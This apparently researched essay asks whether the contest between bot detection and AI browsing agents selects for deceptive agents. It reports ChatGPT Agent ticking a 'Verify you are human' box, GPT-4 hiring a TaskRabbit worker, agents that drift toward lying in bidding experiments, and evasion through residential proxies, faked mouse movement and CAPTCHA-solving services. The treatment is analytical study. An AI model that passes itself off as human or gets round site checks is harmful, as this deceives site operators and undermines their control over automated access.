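# Does the arms race between bot detection and automated agents select for deceptive agents?

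## What is being asked, and how selection could work

A bot is a program that uses a website or online service automatically. Search engines use bots to index pages, researchers use them to collect data, and criminals use them to try stolen passwords on many login pages. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates of between 30% and 50% for the share of web traffic that comes from bots. For decades, site owners have used bot detection to tell bots from people and turn away the unwanted ones. Bot makers have often responded by making their programs look human. Some bots are now AI agents, in which a language model decides what to do next to carry out a user's task. If sites turn away agents that admit to being agents, the ones that hide it may do better. The question is whether that pressure produces deceptive agents, or only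 developers who hide their software.

Booking a restaurant table is the usual example of what such an agent does. TechRadar's *OpenAI's first AI Agent is here* describes a demonstration in which Operator, an early browsing agent from OpenAI, reserves a table through the booking site OpenTable. Suppose an agent doing this finds a table for four and then meets a checkbox labelled "I am not a robot". It could hand the browser back to its user, give up, or tick the box. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Operator* that it had trained Operator to ask the user to take over at a CAPTCHA, a test meant to let people through and keep programs out. In July 2025 a later OpenAI product, ChatGPT Agent, ticked such a box by itself. Futurism quotes a screenshot in which the agent tells its user, "now I'll click the 'Verify you are human' checkbox". The OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security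 Concerns* (2025) classes the episode as a hazard, meaning that harm could plausibly follow but had not yet occurred.

It is harder than it looks to tell whether the agent lied there, because the check depends very little on the words beside the box.

### What a site can observe

The simplest signal a site can use is the name a visitor gives. A web request can include a user-agent string, which names the visiting software, and a site can block requests by that name. A site can also publish a file called robots.txt that lists which bots should stay out of which pages. Both defences work only if bot operators cooperate, because they can put any name in the user-agent string and nothing forces a bot to obey robots.txt. When Fayolle and colleagues sent twelve tools to test sites in early 2026, these two defences stopped only one, the scraper Scrapy, which obeys robots.txt by default. A cryptographic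 signature makes a name more reliable. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent allowlisting*, a site can check the signature on a request to confirm that it came from ChatGPT.

The network address shows where a connection comes from. An address in a data centre suggests a program and a household address suggests a person, though neither proves much. Cloudflare, a security company whose services about a fifth of websites use, offers a free bot blocker. In the same tests, it let through crude scrapers that openly gave their tools' names, because it stopped only traffic from known data centres and the scrapers were connecting from a university. An agent on the user's own laptop has the user's address. Agents that run in the cloud can use residential proxies, which are services that route traffic through household connections. Two of the cloud agents in the study did so, and their visits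 came from more than thirty different networks.

Fingerprinting recognises software by its technical traits, whatever name it gives. The opening message of an encrypted connection lists the options the software supports, in an order typical of that software, and a script in the page can read the fonts, screen size and number of processor cores. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) found in *FP-Agent* that ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 cores and a single font, Calibri, whichever operating system it reported. Browser fingerprinting works less well on agents that drive an ordinary browser on the user's machine. Three of the seven agents in the study produced the same browser fingerprint on a Mac.

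A visitor's typing, scrolling and mouse movements reveal more. Wang and colleagues ran seven agents a thousand times each on a mock site where they had to book a flight, shop and post in a forum, and 56 students did the same tasks. People type slowly and unevenly, and often press one key before releasing the last. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, when told to type, left less than a millisecond between keys. Other agents pasted their text or jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier trained on such traits distinguished the agents from people, and from one another, almost without error, while Cloudflare's detection caught one of the seven. But these traits are accidents of how developers built the tools, and developers can change them.

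A site can also set the visitor a task. Some CAPTCHAs set a puzzle that is hard for programs. A proof-of-work check makes the visitor's computer do a small calculation, which is almost no work for one reader but adds up for someone who wants millions of pages. The "I am not a robot" box is part of a newer design that relies on fingerprints and behaviour. Google's reCAPTCHA, the best-known product of this type, looks at cursor movements, cookies and browsing history, and the tick mostly gives it a chance to take these measurements. When running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model, two agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence that Fayolle and colleagues set up.

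### Silence, imitation and false statement

On the traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a belief that one knows or believes to be false. Unlike lying, deceiving doesn't require a statement. For example, a man who puts on a police uniform to pass for an officer deceives without saying anything. Several philosophers hold that keeping a person in the dark is not deception, because someone who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is holds no false belief about it, while someone who thinks it is Riga does. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, also treats withholding information as separate from deception.

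An agent that does its task without identifying itself withholds a fact, and this can leave the site with a false belief that nobody intended. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions of Claude driving an ordinary Chrome browser, with no attempt at disguise, and ran them through four detectors that could only classify a session as human or bot. Three of the four labelled between 30% and 39% of the agent sessions human. Once the researchers added "agent" as a possible answer, their detectors recognised every agent session. The errors arose because the detectors' designers had left out a category. Silence comes closer to deception when a developer knows that the site will read it as "human" and keeps quiet for that reason, in which case the developer is the one deceiving the site.

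A developer can make an agent imitate a human visitor by routing it through residential IP addresses, or by adding wobbly mouse movements that serve no purpose on the page. Creating false evidence in this way is deception on almost any definition, but the deceiver is the developer, or the customer who switched the feature on, and the model may have no information that it is happening.

A false statement can come from the operator or from the model itself. If an agent types "yes, I'm a person" into a chat window because its operator's instructions contain that line, the operator is deceiving the site through the model. If nothing in the instructions asks for it and the model writes it to get the booking made, the deception is the model's own. The AI literature mostly defines deception by its effects, which avoids the objection that a program has no intentions. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey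 by Park and colleagues, counts a system as deceptive when it systematically causes false beliefs in others in order to promote some outcome other than the truth. A later survey, also titled *AI Deception* (2025), requires that the receiver act on the false belief and that the system benefit. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) usefully adds that the system must not itself operate as though the false claim were true. An agent that tells the site it is human while reporting its own automated steps to its user would meet this condition.

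ChatGPT Agent's ticking of the box is a borderline case by these tests. Given the box's label, the tick was on its face a false claim, and the agent benefited from it. But the agent told its user what it was doing, and it may have treated the box as just another form field. One click can't show a systematic tendency. Testing for one would require varying the stakes and the wording to see whether the false claims change with them.

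### Three levels of selection

Selection needs variation, copies that resemble their originals, and differences in how often each variant gets copied. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a nearly minimal case. Twenty agents running on one language model answered arithmetic problems, and they differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before it starts work. When an agent went bankrupt, one with an altered copy of a successful agent's prompt replaced it. Where the market fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. Where it charged for each token (roughly, each word) of output and did not fine mistakes, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because prompts that kept answers short also kept the model from working out the sums. No agent knew the rules or received any feedback, so scheming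 cannot explain the result.

Among bots, too, a trait can spread because it comes with another, useful trait. Simple scrapers cannot run the code that many modern pages depend on, so developers have a reason other than hiding to run their agents in full browsers, which also makes the agents look more like people. In the experiment's neutral condition, where the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. Ten runs could not distinguish this change from chance, but it might reflect a bias in how the copying model rewrote prompts. Without this control, one might conclude that selection caused the whole rise to 94%. Likewise, a growing number of disguised bots is weak evidence that detection caused the growth. A better test would compare places with detection to places without it.

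Selection could act first on products in a market. Agents differ in how openly they identify themselves, customers move to those that finish the job, and competitors copy the successful ones. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that competition drives developers so strongly that nearly all industrial AI development amounts to natural selection. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that the grave danger comes only if AI systems "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision. Until then, they argue, AI systems are closer to livestock, which people breed for traits they want. Bots fall somewhere between these two accounts, because developers breed them but sites decide which ones get through. A developer who keeps whatever gets through may be breeding for concealment without wanting it. The market claim gains support if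 products that hide take customers from products that don't, if their advantage is largest where detection is strictest, and if competitors then copy the hiding. It loses support if agents that identify themselves hold their share on strict sites, or if concealment is just as common among bots that nobody tries to block.

A developer or customer also chooses settings and tools for an existing model: its system prompt, its browser, the address it connects from, and whether a "stealth mode" is on. People can change these in an afternoon and copy them from one another. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that AI developers already run cycles of variation and selection on system prompts as well as on whole models. Selection of settings would have strong support if developers turned disguise on after sites refused their agents and off again where it gained them nothing. It would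 count against the claim if developers kept the defaults after refusals, or tried disguise and dropped it because it failed.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on prompts. Six language models bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios, where the client could not see the bidders' real capabilities. Each agent then reviewed the session and rewrote its own instructions. In a version whose rules allowed deception, the win rate of Alibaba's Qwen rose from 12% to 56%, and a larger share of its turns contained falsehoods. Ying and colleagues report a drift toward deception even when the agents reflected without guidance. However, in single-round bidding before any rewriting, each model told at least one falsehood in 84% or more of its sessions, though nobody had mentioned deception. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that agents get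 better at lying than that they start lying. It also contains no detector, and lying helped agents win because the client could not check their claims.

The deepest level is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Suppose a developer trains an agent on sites that turn bots away and rewards it for completed bookings. Training will reinforce whatever got the agent past the check, whether or not the developer looks at what that was. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) compares this kind of training to predators' pressure on prey, which favours camouflage, but it offers this only as a structural analogy and leaves the mechanism to later work. Good evidence would come from two training runs that differed only in whether the model faced a detector. Afterwards, only the model that had faced one would hide that it was automated, without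 being told to, on sites and tasks it had never met. Experiments that train language models against monitors come closest to this. If the two models behaved alike, that would count against the claim. If the hiding stops when someone deletes a line from the system prompt, it was a setting. Deceptiveness becomes a trait that the model carries into other work only through a change in the weights.

### When disguise pays

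For a developer, the choice between an open agent and a disguised one comes down to money per attempted visit. Let a_h be the share of visits that sites serve to declared agents and a_d the share they serve to disguised ones. Let v be the value of a served visit, c the cost of disguise per visit, q the chance of being caught on any one visit, and L the loss if caught. The declared agent earns a_h·v on average, and the disguised agent earns a_d·v − c − q·L. Disguise therefore pays when

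(a_d − a_h)·v > c + q·L

The left side is the visits a developer loses by being open, and the right side is what the developer loses by hiding. Biologists have reached a similar view of signals between animals. An older theory held that honest signals had to be a burden to produce, but Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, explain that signals stay honest because of what an animal could lose by cheating. An agent needs almost no resources to send its true name, so if anything keeps the name true, it is what a false one would put at risk.

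Suppose, with invented figures, that sites serve every disguised visit and 80% of declared ones (a_d = 1.0, a_h = 0.8), a served visit is worth $0.50, disguise costs $0.02 a visit, and one disguised visit in a thousand is discovered. Declaring then costs 0.2 × $0.50 = $0.10 a visit in lost access. If being caught costs $50, disguise costs $0.02 + $0.05 = $0.07 a visit, so it pays. If being caught costs $100, disguise costs $0.12 a visit and does not pay. The break-even loss from being caught is $80.

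If sites and courts raise L, developers may switch to a better disguise instead of to openness, because q depends on c: spending more on a disguise can make it harder to detect. Suppose a better disguise costs $0.07 a visit and is caught one time in ten thousand. At L = $50 its total cost is $0.075 a visit, slightly more than the cheap disguise, so developers would choose the cheap one. At L = $100 its total cost is $0.08, compared with $0.12 for the cheap disguise and the $0.10 lost by being open. The better disguise is then the best choice, and it stays profitable until L reaches $300. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reaches a related result. In its general model of how humans control AI systems, when evaluation is imperfect, penalties favour genuine compliance only within a range, and stronger ones can favour evasion or the mere appearance of compliance.

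How fast would disguise spread? The standard rule of selection, which Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, sets out, multiplies each variant's share by its success and divides by the average success:

new share = old share × own success ÷ average success

Suppose sites serve every visit from disguised agents and 80% of visits from declared ones. Let success be the share of visits served, ignore all costs, and start with disguised agents at 10% of the population. Average success is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, so after one round the disguised share is 0.1 ÷ 0.82, or 12.2%. The ratio of disguised to declared agents grows by a quarter each round. The disguised share is 25% after five rounds, just under 51% after ten, and 91% after twenty. If sites serve 95% of declared visits, disguised agents still become the majority, but not until the forty-third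 round.

Including costs changes the result more. At L = $50 the disguised agent nets $0.43 a visit and the declared one $0.40, and if shares grow in proportion to those earnings, the crossing takes 31 rounds. At L = $100 the disguised share shrinks from the start. Harris also describes the Price equation, which divides any change in a trait's average into a part due to selection and a part due to changes during copying. In the cost-free example, the first round's rise of 2.2 percentage points is all selection, because the example assumes perfect copying. Real developers alter their agents between versions for many reasons, and Pilgrim and colleagues tried to measure that second part with their neutral market. In Harris's own model, of AI systems that design their successors, genuine capability and deceiving human evaluators both add to a system's success, so selection favours both. Similarly,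 an agent that hides would beat an equally capable one that does not.

These numbers are treated as fixed, but in practice sites respond. As disguised visits multiply, sites have more reason to improve detection, which lowers a_d and raises q. Sites may also begin to welcome declared agents or refuse them more harshly. Either way, a_h has to be measured by sending declared agents to real sites. Disguise can also backfire, as Fayolle and colleagues found when stealth modes often made agents easier to detect. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* points out that a population of signallers can settle into a mixture of honesty and dishonesty. An analysis of equilibria alone cannot show which mixture it will reach. A lawsuit or a ban from a large platform affects the whole product at once rather than a single visit, and a firm with a reputation to lose has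 more at stake than an anonymous scraper. Some developers will not disguise their agents however much they could gain from it.

The model also has no term for the language model's weights. A developer who finds that the inequality holds can rent household IP addresses and leave the language model unchanged. Disguised agents could then take over the entire market without any language model having learned to deceive.

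## CAPTCHAs and the trade in solving them

The CAPTCHA, for years the web's standard defence against bots, set a task and admitted any visitor who completed it. A program needed only the right answer to get through, so bot makers had no reason to make it seem human. Once programs could do the tasks, sites began to judge whether a visitor looked like a person, which gave bot makers a reason to make their programs seem human.

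### The bet behind the first tests

In 1996 the computer scientist Moni Naor proposed, in an unpublished draft, that websites could keep programs out with a version of the Turing test. In the original test, a human judge converses with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine. Naor wanted a computer to be the judge. He suggested tasks that were easy for people but hard for the software of the time, such as reading handwriting or recognising a facial expression.

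Luis von Ahn and colleagues coined the name, which stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Their 2003 paper, *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security*, modeled the test on cryptography, where a code is safe as long as nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem quickly. A CAPTCHA relies on an unsolved AI problem instead. The paper counted a problem as hard if no existing program solved it often enough in a given time and AI researchers agreed that such a program would be difficult to write. A large share of people had to be able to pass the test, and any program that passed had to be convertible into a solution to the hard problem. The designers therefore expected to benefit either way, because sites could tell people from programs if the test held, and somebody would have advanced AI if it failed.

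Most early CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters. Sites kept making them harder to read, and bot makers kept improving their programs to read them. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) describes one such exchange involving Xrumer, a $540 program that posted spam on web forums. The October 2008 version could read the standard tests of several major forum packages. The makers of those packages changed their tests, and by 2010 Xrumer could read only one of them. Here detection selected for ability, since each release had to read better than the last to keep its customers. But in August 2009 Xrumer's author connected it to services that paid people to read the tests.

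At the time, Motoyama and colleagues thought careful sites had largely beaten software solvers. A site could switch to a new style of CAPTCHA in a day, while the attacker had to write a new program to solve it. One specialised solver read 30% of the reCAPTCHA images from early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009. Then reCAPTCHA changed its images again, and nobody updated the solver.

That advantage was gone by 2014, when automated tools could read distorted text with over 99% accuracy, according to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023). Google switched to photographs, asking visitors to pick out the squares that showed a bus or a fire hydrant. It also added the background scoring behind the "I am not a robot" box and showed the photographs only to visitors who scored badly. A later version, reCAPTCHA v3, has no puzzle and just gives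 the site a score between 0 and 1. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) searched the landing pages of some 350,000 popular sites for the four main services, and two-thirds of the installations it found were v3.

### Answers at a dollar a thousand

The 2003 bet left another outcome possible, since an attacker could pass the test without any progress in AI by paying a person to take it. Motoyama and colleagues studied this trade from both sides. As customers, they opened accounts with eight solving services and sent each one a CAPTCHA every five minutes for about five months. The CAPTCHAs came from 25 popular sites and from reCAPTCHA. They also signed up as workers with two of the sites that hand out images to solvers. To avoid solving tests for spammers themselves, they sent each image back to the same company as customers and submitted the answer they bought.

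The services charged between $1 and $20 per thousand answers. The median answer took 14 seconds, fast enough for most sites, and seven of the eight services got between 86% and 89% of answers right. Advertisements had offered workers as much as $10 per thousand answers in 2007, but by 2010 they commonly offered 75 cents, and some workers earned 50 cents. To find out where the workers lived, the researchers sent images that asked for the current time in 14 languages, and 78% of the replies that gave a time matched China's time zone.

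Hired people also coped with new tests better than software did. In December 2009 Microsoft introduced a test on one of its sites that asked visitors to tell cats from dogs. About five weeks later a solving service was selling answers at double its usual price, and slightly under half of the answers were right. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a software solver that cost $10,000 to write and succeeded 30% of the time would have to be used more than 65 million times before it became cheaper than workers at 50 cents per thousand tests solved. Sites usually changed their tests long before that. The owner of one solving service, who had tried automation, told the researchers it was "a big waste of time."

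They concluded that a CAPTCHA adds a cost to each attempt and works when that cost is more than the attempt is worth. An earlier study had estimated that one spam email for pharmaceuticals earned about $0.00001. At $1 per thousand answers, a spammer who opens a new email account has to send 100 messages from it to earn back the price of the CAPTCHA. If the provider closes the account before then, the spammer loses money. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, calls the test's original premise "economic rather than cryptographic". That fits how CAPTCHAs came to work, but the reasoning in the 2003 paper came from cryptography, and the economics became clear only when people started selling answers.

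CAPTCHA-solving services still operate. Ousat and colleagues tested seven of them in 2026 and found prices from 10 cents to $5 per thousand answers. On the version of reCAPTCHA that shows photographs, all seven gave accepted answers in all 100 trials. Some took under ten seconds, which suggests software, and others took 40 to 90 seconds, which would fit human workers, but a customer could use either kind interchangeably. An AI agent could also use such a service, or recruit a person itself, as GPT-4 did with a TaskRabbit worker in a test reported in 2023. At a dollar per thousand, an answer costs 0.2% of the 50 cents that a served visit was worth in the earlier worked example, so the price would hardly deter anyone who wanted a restaurant booking.

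### How people lost their lead

Searles and colleagues paid 1,400 people to solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds then in use, and compared the results with those of the best published attacks.

| Test | People: time | People: accuracy | Programs: time | Programs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 s | 71–85% | 1.4 s | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
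| reCAPTCHA photographs | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| hCaptcha photographs | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |
| Geetest slider puzzle | 28–30 s | not available | 5.3 s | 96% |

The comparison in the table is rougher than it looks. The figures for programs come from separate papers, each with its own set-up and version of the test. For distorted text, "accuracy" among people means how often at least two of the three people who saw an image gave the same answer. The checkbox figure matches the share of participants whom Google let through on the click alone, so Google sent between 15% and 29% of real people on to a photograph puzzle. Even so, programs did much better than people on distorted text and about as well on reCAPTCHA's photographs.

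A year later, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, reported solving all of reCAPTCHA's photograph tests, where earlier attacks had solved 68% to 71%. Their program needed about as many puzzles to get through as a person did. They had further trained a freely available image-recognition model on about 14,000 labelled pictures. Most of the program's ability therefore came from general research on computer vision, and the test had done little to prompt its development. The scoring behind the puzzles also affected the program. When it kept using the same network address, it got through easily 20 times, but on the 21st run reCAPTCHA was still showing it new puzzles after about 200.

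By 2026, solving CAPTCHAs no longer required special training or much money. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, passed 92.6% of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions with free models running on an ordinary laptop. The models solved only about half of the individual puzzles, but a session can include several. An earlier solver built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had cost $24 per thousand puzzles, more than any of the human services charged in 2010. Sivakorn and Gottlieb also got an off-the-shelf AI assistant to pass reCAPTCHA using only plain-language instructions.

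General-purpose models have a less consistent record. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, which tested models from 2025, found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of the time and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. OpenAI's GPT-5 did much worse because it reasoned for so long that the puzzles timed out. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码* (2026) that GPT-6 had cleared all 48 levels of a browser game that parodies CAPTCHAs, with tasks such as drawing a perfect circle and parking a car. The same month, Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, relayed an account of a Claude model, powerful enough for Anthropic to restrict access to it, that could not decide which of several shapes was the odd one out before the puzzle expired. This is only one transcript, and the time limit contributed to the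 failure, as it did with GPT-5. The company hCaptcha maintains that models still have gaps on tasks that take people a few seconds, and that its puzzles change as the models improve.

### Ability and resemblance

A puzzle tests whether a visitor can produce the right answer, by any means, while hidden scoring tests how closely the visitor resembles the site's ordinary users. Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* promotes a hidden-scoring product that judges visitors by how they type and move the mouse.

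A program can be better than people at the ability a CAPTCHA tests and still pass, so a CAPTCHA can test an ability people have without testing resemblance to them. A program that reads distorted text in under a second with 99.8% accuracy would pass a text puzzle, but its speed would give it away on a test of resemblance. To get it through the second kind of test, its developer may have to make it slower and clumsier than it needs to be. Pauses added to look human only help the program be mistaken for a person, while better reading is also useful for other work.

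Resembling a person is therefore closer to deception than solving the test is. A program that reads distorted letters gives true evidence of its ability, and the site's operator wrongly assumes that only people have that ability. A developer who adds pauses or fakes mouse movements creates false evidence. Hiring a person to answer falls in between, because the answer is human but the customer lets the operator believe that it came from the visitor.

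Tests that score how closely a visitor resembles a human did stop most of the solving trade. The services that always passed reCAPTCHA's photograph test earned a passing score from reCAPTCHA v3 in only 23% of attempts on average, and three of the seven never did. Ousat and colleagues think this is because the score depends on the customer's browsing history, which doesn't change when a worker elsewhere supplies the answer.

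AI agents do better, though how much better depends on the test. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared five detection systems on five tasks, including a sign-up form and a product review. Each system received 150 sessions, split equally among simple scripts, tools that take over a real browser, and AI agents. The systems caught between 33% and 87% of the sessions. Roundtable's own product came first, followed by reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha, and the two systems that rely mainly on information about the device and network came last. Roundtable has not released the data, and it did not measure how often each system mistook people for bots. A system that rejected everybody would have scored 100%, so the ranking shows little about how well the systems tell bots from people.

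A good score may depend little on acting human. Ousat and colleagues ran four agents through reCAPTCHA v3 and changed only the browser and account they used. With no Google account, or a new one, every agent scored 0.1. In a browser with a long-used account, all four got through in at least 18 of 20 runs, and the few failures were agents not finishing the login. It made no difference whether an agent typed letter by letter or filled in the whole field at once. An assistant that works in its owner's everyday browser could therefore pass on the owner's history without imitating anyone. The site's operator may still believe that a person is at the keyboard, but all the agent has done is not say otherwise. A criminal who obtained such an account would have the same advantage.

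Some researchers have trained software directly against the score. Ousat and colleagues cite two such projects. In the first, a program learned mouse movements that earned a passing score 97.4% of the time in a simplified setting. The second used the v3 score as the reward, trained for months on the live service, and evaded detection in up to 99.6% of attempts. This is selection by a detector acting on a model's weights, and it rewarded looking human. But the researchers chose that goal, so the model did not pick up concealment while learning to do something else. A program that only moves a mouse also has no other tasks to which concealment could spread.

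Tests of ability can also favour the wrong agents in a way the 2003 paper did not address. When Ousat and colleagues asked Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant, to log in to their test sites, it declined every time and cited concerns about bypassing the login checks. Roundtable notes that many agents refused to attempt hCaptcha's puzzles, though most could easily solve them when they tried. Roundtable counted those refusals as successful detections. Once most agents can solve a puzzle, the agents it still stops include those whose developers told them not to try. If customers then switched to agents that did try, the market would select against restraint, but none of these studies checked whether customers switch.

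### Who bears the cost

These tests also take up people's time and lead some to quit. Searles and colleagues found that average solving time rose by about 0.09 seconds per year of age, or 4.5 seconds between a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old. In a follow-up study, 174 of the 574 people who started gave up before the end. Those who met the CAPTCHAs while creating accounts were more than twice as likely to quit as those who had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs. All of them were paid volunteers, so the figures don't measure how many customers a shop would lose. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 people using reCAPTCHA's checkbox version, concluded that sites should stop using it.

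CAPTCHAs also cost people more than they cost bot operators. Participants in a study by Searles and colleagues took 15 to 26 seconds to solve a photograph puzzle. At the roughly $8 an hour they were paid, that time is worth 3 to 6 cents, while an attacker can buy a solution for a tenth of a cent. Hidden scoring spares most people the puzzle, but Plesner and colleagues warn that reCAPTCHA v3 may lock out people whose browsing history is not convincing enough. With only a score, these people have no puzzle they can solve to get in. Many sites therefore fall back on photograph puzzles, which Sivakorn and Gottlieb call the weakest link in the defence.

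The case for keeping CAPTCHAs is that attackers have to solve far more of them than honest visitors do. Someone who opens one email account loses a few seconds, while a spammer who wants a million accounts has to pay $1,000. Motoyama and colleagues saw the CAPTCHA as a cheap first barrier that saves a site from using more intrusive ones, such as a code sent by text message, on everybody. In 2010, Google already asked for a code only after a visitor had passed a CAPTCHA and then done something suspicious, such as opening several accounts from one address. hCaptcha says that it regularly sees attack traffic fall by 70% to 90%. That figure comes from a seller and measures attempts rather than harm, so the fall could come entirely from the least profitable attackers giving up. Even then, the site would have gained something at very little cost.

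How much the provider gains from a CAPTCHA depends on the price of an answer. At 10 cents per thousand, the lowest price that Ousat and colleagues found, the spammer's new account pays for itself after ten messages instead of a hundred, so the provider has to close it that much sooner. With a free solver on the spammer's own laptop, the number of messages needed falls close to zero.

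## Advertising fraud, where passing for human is the product

Advertisers pay for visits they believe people made, so the fraudster's product is a program that passes for a person. A spammer who buys CAPTCHA answers, by contrast, wants the email account that the test protects.

### What a fake view earns

Websites sell much of their ad space by auction in the milliseconds before a page loads. The site owner offers the space through a selling platform, advertisers bid through a buying platform, and the winner pays when its ad appears or when someone clicks on it. A program that loads the page triggers the same auction as a person. Krebs on Security (2016), a news site, reported an assumed average price of $13 per thousand views for video ads, or 1.3 cents a view. A fraudster can collect this money by running the site that shows the ads, or by pretending to run it. A fraudster can also sell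 visits to site owners who want a bigger audience and may not know that the visitors are bots.

A bot that the advertising companies recognise should earn nothing, even if the page loads for it as normal. The platforms can keep its visit out of the auction, advertisers can decline to bid, or a checking firm can strike the view from the bill afterwards. In the earlier inequality, a_h now stands for the share of a declared bot's visits that earn money. If that share is zero, disguise pays whenever

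a_d·v > c + q·L

With v at 1.3 cents, the fraud is profitable only if the disguise and the risk together cost less than that per view. A heavier penalty L may lead a fraudster to give up or buy a better disguise, but it won't lead one to run declared bots, because nobody would knowingly pay for their views. The developer of a restaurant-booking agent can declare it, since the restaurant gets a real customer either way.

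### Methbot

Aleksandr Zhukov ran the operation known as Methbot from September 2014 to December 2016. His company, Media Methane, posed as an advertising network, and other networks paid it to place ads on websites. According to *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud* (2021), from the U.S. Attorney's Office in Brooklyn, he rented more than 2,000 servers in data centres to load the ads on blank pages, and claimed that the pages belonged to more than 6,000 publishers, including The New York Times.

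Zhukov and his programmers forged much of the evidence that a site can collect about a visitor. The bots falsely reported that they had screens and mice and ran ordinary browsers on personal computers. They moved a simulated mouse, scrolled, clicked a random number of times and stopped videos midway. They got past CAPTCHAs, accepted cookies and appeared to be signed in to Facebook, Twitter and Google. Zhukov also leased more than 765,000 network addresses and registered them under the names of American internet providers, so that the servers would look like home computers. According to the same office's *Russian Cybercriminal Convicted of Defrauding American Companies of Millions of Dollars* (2021), these providers included Comcast and Time Warner Cable, which were also among his victims.

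Estimates of Methbot's takings differ enormously. White Ops (2016), the security firm that exposed it, estimated $3 million to $5 million a day by multiplying the number of views Methbot could generate by an assumed price of $13 per thousand. AdExchanger's *White Ops Blows The Lid Off A $1 Billion-Plus Russian Botnet* converted that to more than $1 billion a year. The safer figure is from the court case, where prosecutors put the victims' payments over the whole scheme at a little more than $7 million, less than three days' income at the low end of the White Ops estimate. Prosecutors also said that Methbot faked billions of views. If that means at least two billion, advertisers paid at most about $3.50 per thousand, so many of the views must have sold cheaply or not at all, unless prosecutors could document only part of the losses.

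White Ops first noticed the bots in September 2015, when the operation was small, and tracked it through several versions until its volume jumped in October 2016. The company published its findings that December. Authorities in Bulgaria arrested Zhukov in 2018, and a jury convicted him of fraud and money laundering in 2021. The judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3.8 million of the more than $4.8 million he had kept.

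### 3ve

While assessing Methbot, Google and White Ops noticed a small bot operation that ran on home computers infected with malware. During 2017 it grew to billions of ad auctions a day. They named it 3ve, pronounced "Eve", because it had three parts. *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018) estimates that at its peak the operation sent 3 billion to 12 billion bid requests a day, though many of these would never have led to a sale. 3ve controlled up to 700,000 infected computers at a time and counterfeited more than 10,000 websites. American prosecutors alleged in *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted* (2018) that one part of the operation had cost businesses more than $29 million.

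The three parts hid in different ways. The first ran in data centres but sent its traffic through infected computers and hijacked corporate addresses. The second ran on infected computers, in browser windows their owners couldn't see. The third sent its traffic only through other data centres, which made it the easiest to detect but gave it far more bandwidth. The operators kept running it anyway, apparently because the best-disguised method was not always the most profitable.

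Google and White Ops also watched the operators change their disguise in response to detection. The operators rewrote parts of their code after each spike in activity and found new addresses when companies blocked the old ones. At first, they hijacked addresses from networks that had fallen out of use. After companies began to block these, the operators also impersonated active networks, so that blocking them would risk blocking legitimate traffic too. According to the indictment, the operators' servers checked whether security companies had flagged particular infected computers.

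Some of the software's features served only to evade detection. It stopped White Ops's detection script from loading and avoided committing fraud on machines that seemed to belong to security researchers. These features are better evidence that detection shaped the software than a realistic browser would be, because a bot may need a full browser just to display the ads. Google and White Ops compare the operators to a professional software company that could try out different versions of its product. Trying out versions in this way is a form of selection in which people write the variants and choose among them.

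Blocking addresses would have interrupted 3ve only temporarily, so Google and White Ops brought together more than a dozen other companies and studied the operation for months. They hid the investigation from 3ve's operators, who would have learned from each visible block which disguise had failed. In late 2018, after police in Malaysia had arrested one of the suspects, the FBI took control of 31 web domains and searched 89 servers. Requests from the part of 3ve that ran on infected computers fell almost to zero within 18 hours of the start of the takedown. Prosecutors charged eight people, three of whom were already in custody.

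Google and White Ops write that, until these cases, the main risk for most fraudsters was having their operation shut down, which had not stopped them from starting another. Prison is a much larger loss (L), but Zhukov's sentence did not come until five years after White Ops exposed him.

### A public list of sellers

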